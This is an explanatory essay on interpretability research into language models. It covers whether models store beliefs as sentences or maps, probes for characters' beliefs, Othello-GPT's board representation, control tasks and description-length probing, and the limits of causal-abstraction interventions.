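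### Sentences or a labelled diagram

None of these researchers set out to test whether beliefs take the form of sentences or maps, and a lookup of matching labels fits both. The result could be six sentences, one for each fact, or a diagram with a box for Greg and a box for Laura, each containing a country, an occupation and a food. Moving "Italy" to the other box would change the answer to a question about where Greg lives in the same way as rewriting the sentence about Italy.

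One way to tell a diagram from a set of sentences would be to give the model a text with several facts about each person, then swap only the name labels in its representation of that text. If the model stores a diagram with one box per person, this swaps the names on the boxes, so each person's country, occupation and food should all change together. If it stores six separate sentences, each with its own record of the name, a researcher would have to change them one at a time. But even if all the facts changed together, the model could still be storing sentences, because several sentences could share a single symbol for each person.

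Testing propositions that are hard to draw would also help. "Greg lives in Italy or Peru" and "Somebody here is a nurse" are easy to write as sentences, but a diagram needs an added convention for each. Finding "or" with a probe, as a reusable part with the two countries in its scope, would be better evidence for a sentence-like format than any number of correct pairs.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked for a more connected representation in texts about objects moving in and out of boxes. Its probes did not find the state of all the boxes consistently represented at the final token in Llama-3.1-70B. This makes it less likely that the model compresses the scene into one activation, but such a representation could still be spread over several tokens.

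### What a character believes

"Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk" includes another sentence, and it can be true when that sentence is false. Margolis and Laurence argued that maps cannot easily represent beliefs about beliefs. Experiments on whether language models can represent them usually compare what a character believes with what is true in the story, which is not necessarily what the model believes about the world.

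Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories about what characters see and believe. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a co-worker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or does not. They added a statement about the milk and trained linear probes on single attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, at the last token. The best probe for whether the statement was true in the story reached 97.8% accuracy, and the best for whether Noor believed it reached 78.3%. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief.

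| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

Noor believes the statement exactly when the first and third columns match. If a head represents the values in those columns separately, no linear probe can read Noor's belief from them. The same problem arises with a list that marks a sentence true when two numbers are equal.

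This makes two of the study's other results harder to interpret. A four-way probe, which classified the story's truth and Noor's belief together, reached 79.0% accuracy, where chance is 25%. The probe computes four weighted sums and picks the largest, so it could tell all four rows apart using only whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true. A neural network with 256 hidden units also raised accuracy overall, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of more complex structure in some heads. But the network could have combined the two facts itself. The 78.3% accuracy of an ordinary linear probe is better evidence that the model had already computed what Noor believes.

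Steering along that linear probe's direction nevertheless had almost no effect on Mistral's answers. Steering worked better with the four-way probe's direction for statements that the character believes but that are false in the story. It raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66% but lowered accuracy on true-belief stories from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which Mistral answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%. For DeepSeek-7B, this share rose only from 37% to 38%, because gains on false beliefs came with losses on true ones. Such a trade-off would also occur if the direction partly represented "the character did not see it".

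In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) added control tasks, which check whether a probe could do well without any real representation of belief. They found that larger models and fine-tuned ones represent others' beliefs better, and that these representations are more than a by-product of chance correlations. Changes to the prompt easily disrupted the representations, but editing the activations could correct some of the models' wrong answers.

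Models' behaviour suggests that they do not always keep one character's knowledge separate from another's. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, asked Olmo2 13b about a character who always knows where an object is. What another character knew still influenced the model's answers, as did the use of verbs such as "thinks".

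A model doesn't have to store a character's belief before it is asked about it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that binds together a character, an object and the object's state. When a question about the character's belief arrives, the mechanism looks back at what the character observed, and what it retrieves depends on what the character could see. A probe applied before the question might therefore find what Noor saw but no complete representation of what Noor believes.

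In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han separated what a character believes from the fact that it is a belief. Their texts had the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for a small set of directions in the model's activations along which copying values from another text would make the model answer with that text's colour. In Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, the directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, 87–95% as effectively. They call these directions a value slot, which carries the colour but not whether the colour is real or only believed.

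The model makes that distinction at the end of the question, using other directions that the researchers call a router. When they copied these directions from a text about a belief concerning a different object of a different colour, the model answered a question about the cup's real colour with the colour Anna believed it to be, and never with the other object's colour. Belief and reality have separate routers, and removing the belief router from an otherwise normal run of OLMo-2 reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%.

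A linear probe at the colour word also distinguished perfectly between colours from the belief clause and colours from the reality clause, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The interventions show that the directions controlling the answer there do not encode this distinction, so a researcher who had only the probe result could wrongly conclude that the model reads a "belief" tag stored with the colour.

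A value slot shared between belief and reality resembles Fodor's idea that the same mental sentence can play different roles, but two diagrams in the same colours, one labelled "Anna" and the other "reality", would also fit the result. Beliefs about beliefs might be more informative. Steele and colleagues found that one model handles what one character thinks another thinks using the same value slot and a new router. This result is preliminary, and the main experiments used a few simple templates and models with no more than 14 billion parameters.

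### Chalmers on propositional interpretability

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should identify a model's propositional attitudes, which are relations such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. Finding the model's concepts is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if researchers find the whole proposition, they still don't know whether the model believes it or aims to make it true. The long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's most important attitudes over time, such as a chess program's goal of winning and its 80% confidence that a certain move will win.

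Chalmers considers probing a start but sees several weaknesses in it. Correlations between activations and facts are easy to find, so researchers also need interventions, like those on networks that play Othello. Researchers have to train an ordinary probe separately for each proposition, so this method can't discover a proposition that nobody anticipated. They also need examples they already know to be true or false, which are easy to get in a miniature world but much harder elsewhere. Ordinary probes also suit beliefs better than goals. Chalmers sees propositional probes as a partial answer, since they build many propositions from a few parts, but still considers them highly regimented.

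One objection is that propositions may be the wrong unit of analysis. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude categories from everyday psychology, and AI systems may fit them even less well than people do. Chalmers replies that some notion close to goals and models of the world will remain useful, even if researchers have to refine it. He also allows "generalized propositional attitudes", whose contents can be sets of possible worlds or spatial structures as well as sentence-like propositions, so propositional interpretability does not require a language of thought. A mouse's map of its surroundings counts, because it represents the world as being a certain way and can be wrong.

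This answers the objection that only sentence-like systems could have such attitudes. But by this standard even a thermostat plausibly has a representation of the temperature and a goal, so finding generalized attitudes in a language model would not show whether it stores information as sentences or as maps.

Lewis's point about maps also causes trouble for the log. Chalmers recognises that a system may have infinitely many attitudes, since believing p arguably involves believing "p or q" for every q, and he suggests logging only the active or most important ones. That shortens the log but doesn't choose the right unit for its entries. For the map of ten cities, a log in English could correctly list every claim about which city is north of which. If Rome then moved to the far north on the map, many entries would change, but none would record the one coordinate that had changed.

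## The Othello board: a representation that became linear when relabelled

In a board game, researchers know the exact state of the model's whole world after every move, so they can check a probe against all of it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the game Othello to find out whether a model trained only on lists of moves would represent the board. (The lead author is not the Li who studied chests and beakers.)

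In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from where the disc lands, and a square can change colour many times in a game.

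### A board the model never saw

Othello-GPT is built like a language model, with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where players can place a disc, each text is a game, and its task is to predict the next move. Its training data didn't include the rules or identify the 60 words as places on a grid. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

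The first version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the model hadn't just memorised games, the researchers retrained it only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games that began with the fourth.

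They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the error rate at each network's best layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training the network barely helped the linear probes but greatly helped the nonlinear ones. The nonlinear probes did poorly on the untrained network, so they could not have been computing the whole board from a record of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

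They also tested whether the model uses this representation. They picked a disc and gradually adjusted the activation at the last move until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also take in unedited information from earlier moves. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per board to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. Such boards never appeared in training, so the model can't have memorised which moves follow them.

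### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes finding a simpler representation while examining single neurons. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the same pattern with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. Black usually moves on odd turns and White on even ones, so the neuron was responding to an opponent's disc on D1 and a disc on E2 that belonged to the player about to move.

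Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. They used the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
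| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Editing the board also became simpler. The researchers turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding that square's "mine" direction to the activation at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, about the same as the earlier method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method and 2.73 with no edit.

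The labels "mine" and "yours" suit the game because swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's. A model that uses these labels needs only one set of rules for both players. Some of Othello-GPT's attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

According to Nanda, researchers disagreed beforehand about whether the representation was linear. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, thought the representation really was nonlinear.

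### Colour as a product of two signs

Simple algebra shows why the linear probes failed on colour. For an occupied square, let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then c = m·t.

| Disc | Player to move | m | t | c = m·t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
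| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the activation carries m and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe can then compute only a score of the form

score = a·m + b·t + d

where a, b and d are constants. The two kinds of case with a black disc score a + b + d and −a − b + d, which average d. The two with a white disc score −a + b + d and a − b + d, which also average d. Since the averages are equal for any choice of a and b, no threshold can put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other. If the four cases are equally common, the best weighted sum for estimating c has a = b = 0, so it ignores the activation altogether.

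A linear probe can still detect whether a square is empty. If it identified every empty square and assigned colours at random to the other 47%, it would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75–80% that linear probes achieved in the two studies.

The algebra also implies that the problem disappears if the turn is fixed, because c equals m when Black is to move and −m when White is. Nanda found that a linear probe for colour was almost perfectly accurate when trained and tested only on odd moves or only on even ones, and that it transferred reasonably well to the other set with its output reversed. Negation had a similar effect on truth probes, where the direction t_P separated true from false in opposite ways for affirmative and negated sentences.

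A nonlinear probe can recover the colour easily, because

c = |m + t| − 1

The sum m + t is 2 or −2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. A small neural network can therefore compute whether the signs match with two hidden units, one that keeps the positive values of m + t and one that keeps the positive values of −(m + t). Nanda suggests that the original nonlinear probe did something equivalent. If so, the model computed who owned each disc, and the probe converted this to colour because the experimenters had trained it to predict colour.

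Whether a representation is linear depends on which property researchers label. Othello-GPT represents ownership linearly and colour nonlinearly in the same activations. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model and give the example of gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance between two objects. A model that calculates gravity might contain a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square.

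Colour and turn together contain the same information as ownership and turn, since m = c·t. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the general point that one can divide a computational system into different sets of variables, depending on which basic interventions one allows. They illustrate it with a circuit that checks whether two signals match, which is the same operation as multiplying signs. If the basic intervention is adding a fixed vector, ownership is the better variable for Othello-GPT, because the same vector makes a disc "mine" on every turn. A vector that makes the disc black would have to reverse each time the turn passed.

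The choice of labels also affects how much a probe's accuracy proves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that one could predict the board with about 80% accuracy from a record of who played on each square and when, without working out which discs had changed colour. The linear probe for colour scored only 74%, so it gave no evidence that the model tracks changes of colour. The linear probe for ownership scored 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

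### Is the board a map?

Neither group asked whether this representation is sentence-like or map-like, so any answer is an inference from their results. As in a map, a single change to the board alters many claims at once, a feature Camp considered important. Changing D3 from "yours" to "mine" also changes how many discs each player has, which lines a new disc could trap and which moves are legal. But as with the ten cities, a list of sentences such as "D3 is mine" could produce the same changes if combined with good inference.

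Counting the stored items doesn't settle the question either. An Othello board takes 64 entries whether it is stored as a map or as a list, because the basic facts about it concern single squares. The cities, by contrast, took far fewer numbers as a map than as a list. Each square also has its own probe directions, and researchers can edit one square without changing the other 63, as they could with a list.

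The contents of the board must be consistent, since each square has exactly one state and some positions can never arise in play. But a probe that assigns each square one of three states will never output two for the same square, whatever the model has stored. The successful edits to impossible boards also suggest that the format allows them. This isn't evidence against a map, because a wooden board can also be set up in an impossible position.

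On a wooden board, you can see that D3 is next to D4 from where the squares are. A system that stores the board as a list needs some other way to keep track of which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues plotted their probes' directions and saw a rough grid, but probes on an untrained network also gave a grid, though a somewhat jumbled one.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for the layout more carefully. Ordinary linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a state. The new probe learned one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and combined them as

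score = r·(Bf)

where B is a grid of numbers that the probe computes from the activation by weighted sums. The same vectors for squares and states serve every position in every game. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe was 99% accurate and had 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. An ordinary compression of the linear probes to the same size was only 85% accurate, so the division into squares and states captures real regularities in the directions.

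The vectors for squares partly reproduced the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares, counted in rows and columns, accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, the 54% fell to 24%, so the statistics of the game explain some of the pattern but not all.

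This looks like a mixture of the two formats. A reusable vector for D3 that combines with a reusable vector for "mine" resembles a name combining with a predicate, while the arrangement of the squares' vectors resembles a map. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself has separate parts for squares and states, and they did not test whether it uses the closeness of neighbouring squares to find legal moves. On the accounts that Williams reviews, the layout would count as a representation only if the model used it in this way.

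### One board or many local rules

There is good evidence that Othello-GPT's board representation is more than a by-product of particular move sequences. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on pairs of games with different rules, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. They could use probes trained on one game to edit the model's board for the other almost as well as with that game's own probes. Another pair had the same rules but scrambled the words for the squares. The probe directions for these two games seemed unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98. Rotating random directions into the best possible alignment gave only 0.68.

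However, the model seems to build this board from many small rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them. Roughly, if a player has placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers correct the mistake. The researchers also found single neurons that detect the lines of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75% of the 1,036 possible lines almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that the model has learned a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a short general algorithm.

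Commenters on the post pointed out that the model may be unable to replay the game move by move, because a replay can take up to 60 sequential steps and the model has only eight layers. It also can't build the current board from the one it computed for an earlier move, because that earlier board becomes available only in the later layers. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a computer ran all its steps at once.

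Local rules and a single board are compatible if the rules all write to the same board and the model then reads its moves from it. The second half of the game is harder to explain this way. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probes had every square right and the earliest at which the model had every legal move right. From about move 30 onwards, the model sometimes got the moves right at an earlier layer than the probes got the board right, and this became more common as the game went on. With few empty squares left, a shortcut such as "this square is empty and has my discs around it" may often be enough. But the model still uses its board at this stage, since editing the board in the second half of a game left only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit.

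The shortcuts or the model's representation of the board may be less reliable late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the probability the model gives to illegal moves rises as the game continues, reaching 7.1% by move 58. However, the model's top choice was legal in 99.94% of the positions Garg tested.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses a single board without using probes. Different openings can lead to the same position, and a model that chose its moves only from the board would continue both in the same way. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that the model trained on random games did well on this test, while the model trained on championship games treated most such pairs of openings differently. When the researchers replaced some of each model's moves with other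 legal ones, the championship model soon began to play illegally, but the random-game model still produced nearly perfect games.

The different treatment of openings is not conclusive by itself, because the way a position arose may reveal something about the players and so about their next moves. The illegal moves are harder to explain if the model relies on an accurate board. But the two versions differed in the amount of training data as well as the kind of games, with the championship model trained on less than a hundredth as much data as the other.

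Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time in a model trained on random routes. But for about half of the combinations of location and destination they tested, the model allowed different onward journeys after two routes to the same place. A probe can therefore recover a position almost perfectly even when the model's predictions from that position vary with the route taken to reach it.

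## What a successful nonlinear probe shows

A nonlinear probe can do part of a computation itself, as the one that read disc colours from Othello-GPT probably did, and a larger probe can do much more. Suppose a model has no information about where cities are, but its activation at the end of "Oslo is north of Rome" still identifies the sentence. A large enough probe, trained on enough labelled sentences about ten cities, could learn their geography from the labels and judge the remaining sentences about them correctly. Its knowledge of geography would then come from the researcher's labels, and it would use the model's activations only to identify each sentence.

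Using only linear probes reduces this risk, but it doesn't remove it, and a linear probe can miss information that the model does have.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also trained probes on a control task, for which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

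| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real tags and the linear probe 97.2%, but the nonlinear probe was far better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer reduced memorisation, but dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off some of a probe's units during training, did not reliably do so.

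Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe memorise.

This means low selectivity isn't entirely due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the same point with a method that trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method still got 74% of random tags right, which calls into question the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe.

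A control task also has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An equivalent control for a truth probe would shuffle the labels "true" and "false" among sentences with the same topic and polarity.

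Control tasks are better at detecting when a probe memorises answers than when it calculates them. For example, a probe with only the two hidden units needed to work out a disc's colour in Othello can't memorise much, so it should be highly selective, but the probe, not the model, would still be doing the last step of the computation.

### The length of the message

Accuracy measures how well a probe does after training but not how much effort this took. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring both at once. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs

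−log₂ p bits

Sending a label takes one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.07 bits if the probe gave it 0.95. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the bits needed to get it to him count too. Alice can send the probe's weights along with the labels. Or she can send the labels in batches, and after each batch both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next batch.

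Suppose there are 1,000 true-or-false labels, and Alice sends the first 100 without a probe, using 100 bits. If the activations contain a clear truth direction, those 100 examples may be enough to train a probe that gives every later label a probability of 0.95. The other 900 labels then take about 67 bits, for a total of 167. If the probe has to learn the facts from the labels, it may do no better than chance until it has trained on 500 of them. The first 500 labels then take 500 bits and the rest take about 37, for a total of 537. The second message is more than three times as long, even though both probes end up equally good.

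Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths in the table are in thousands of bits and include the bits needed to encode the probe's weights.

| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
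| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On ELMo's word embeddings, the starting vectors that don't depend on the rest of the sentence, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags still took a longer message. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags took a shorter message in all ten. Their training method also removed unneeded units from the probe. At ELMo's first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

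Message length also distinguished the trained ELMo from a version whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. In a larger set of sentences, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy in the trained model and 95.7% in the random one, but the message for the random model was about 30% longer.

Message length is a better test than selectivity for the worry about the atlas. A probe that has to learn ten cities' positions from the labels needs a long message. If the model already stores the positions, a probe that has found the coordinates can judge many claims with one short rule, even a nonlinear one. A nonlinear rule makes the message longer, but it only has to be included once, however many sentences the probe judges.

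### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex it is. They take the purpose of probing to be to measure how much information an activation R carries about a property T. This quantity is the mutual information

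I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, apart from sampling error, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. In their English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23. The activations therefore carried at least about 3.38 bits. A weaker probe that left 0.5 bits would have made BERT seem less informative than it is.

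On this view, a probe that finds structure in the activations is no different from one that learns the task. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The random tags also differ from real grammar because "love" always gets the same tag, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb.

The Othello experiments give some support to this argument, because a researcher who tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the model did not represent the board.

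But Pimentel and colleagues draw a conclusion from this argument that undermines it. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its activations, which therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then teach us only about English, not about BERT. They also compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For grammatical relations, BERT's estimated advantage was at most 12% of the total uncertainty. For parts of speech, it had an advantage in only five of eleven languages. Some of the other estimates were negative, which is theoretically impossible, and they attribute this to limited training data. They recommend studying how easy the information is to extract, but don't offer a way to measure it.

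Message length is such a measure, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also shows that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, is equivalent to randomising the representations, which is closer to Pimentel and colleagues' approach.

Measuring information alone gives absurd results for beliefs. Whether "Oslo is north of Rome" is true depends only on the sentence and the world, so activations that identify the sentence also determine whether it is true. By this measure, even an untrained network would have complete information about geography if its activations identified each sentence.

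### Why interventions seemed to settle the matter

If a probe supplies answers it learned in its own training instead of reading them from the model, the model doesn't use whatever the probe has found. Changing the activation until the probe's answer flips should then cause no matching change in the model's output. If the output does change as predicted, the model must be using the information. This reasoning led many researchers to move from probes to interventions.

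Interventions need a way to translate between activations and what they represent. In causal abstraction, the framework that Geiger and colleagues defend, a researcher writes an algorithm with named variables and looks for a map from the network's activations to those variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* on texts such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to" should be completed with "Juana". Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

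To test whether a network uses this algorithm, the researcher runs the network on the text about Juana and Kristi and on a second text, in which the first-named person is the giver. The map turns each activation into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. The researcher replaces those numbers in the first text's list with the ones from the second, reverses the map to get an ordinary activation, and runs the rest of the network. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct.

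The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. The simplest map leaves the activation as it is and assigns each variable to particular neurons. A linear map can rotate the activation first, so a variable can lie along any direction. This reflects the linear representation hypothesis that networks encode information along directions or in flat subspaces of several directions. A nonlinear map can also bend and stretch the space, which allows for information encoded in any shape.

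### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, the method can find any algorithm in any network if there are no limits on the map. First, the possible inputs are countable, as texts are. Second, no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Third, at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it. Fourth, the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. Fifth, the network solves the task, meaning it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

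The theorem holds because each input produces a distinct activation, so a complex enough map can act as a lookup table. When the researcher combines numbers from two texts, the map can identify both texts and look up the output that the algorithm would give for that combination. Reversing the map then produces an activation that makes the network's remaining layers give this output. The intervention succeeds every time, even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm, because the map does.

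Suppose a network correctly answers which of two cities is further north. One algorithm could do this by comparing the cities' coordinates, and another by looking up the sentence in a list. Both give the same answers, so under the theorem's assumptions both align perfectly with the network. Successful interventions through an unrestricted map therefore can't show whether the network's beliefs are stored as coordinates or as a list of sentences.

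The experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned to name the right person, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with every model. Interventions on models with random weights reached 100% accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training.

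A similar pattern appeared in a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both mismatched. With linear maps, the interventions worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept each comparison. With nonlinear maps, this difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps were more than 80% accurate even before the network was trained.

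Linear maps were less likely to be accurate when the model hadn't learned the task. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose as the model learned and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to take this as support for linear encoding, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may have learned some of the task themselves.

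Allowing any map makes the test trivial, but allowing only linear maps means assuming part of what the researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. Researchers with good reason to think that a feature is linear can restrict the map accordingly, and everyone else has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers using probes had already faced this trade-off and never agreed on how to resolve it.

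### Maps that have to generalise

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is very complicated, because the map still lets a researcher control the output. But they deny that every such map explains what the network does. Researchers see only a small sample of a model's behaviour, and a good explanation should help them predict what the model will do on new inputs or after more training. If a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation, and we explain this by a general ability to compare relations, we expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. We would have no reason to expect this if we explained the child's success by a lookup table.

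In work by Huang and colleagues, variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer new versions of a question correctly. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in dollars falls within a certain range may fail when the price is in Turkish lira.

Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. A map they trained on texts with one set of names had low accuracy on texts with different names. The test texts have to contain something that a lookup table would not cover. Holding them out of training is not enough, since the maps for random networks were accurate on held-out texts. The test is also useful only if the map for a model that does use the algorithm can pass it.

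Geiger and colleagues overstate how hard these maps are to learn. They say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them in practice, even with multi-layered networks, but this is true only of an algorithm that copies the first object, for which every kind of map stayed near 50%. The other algorithms were easy to align, so the practical difficulty of finding such maps offers little protection against false results.

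Edits made with the nonlinear probe for Othello worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which is a fairly demanding test of generalisation. This still did not show that disc colour was the variable the model itself used. A comparable test for the ten cities would be to find a map using sentences about eight of them, then check whether edits made with it also work for the other two.

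### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive the right kind of probe from the structure of the network instead of judging probes by their results. They start with two models that give identical outputs for every input. Anything a probe can detect in one should also be detectable in the other, even if the models store it in different coordinates.

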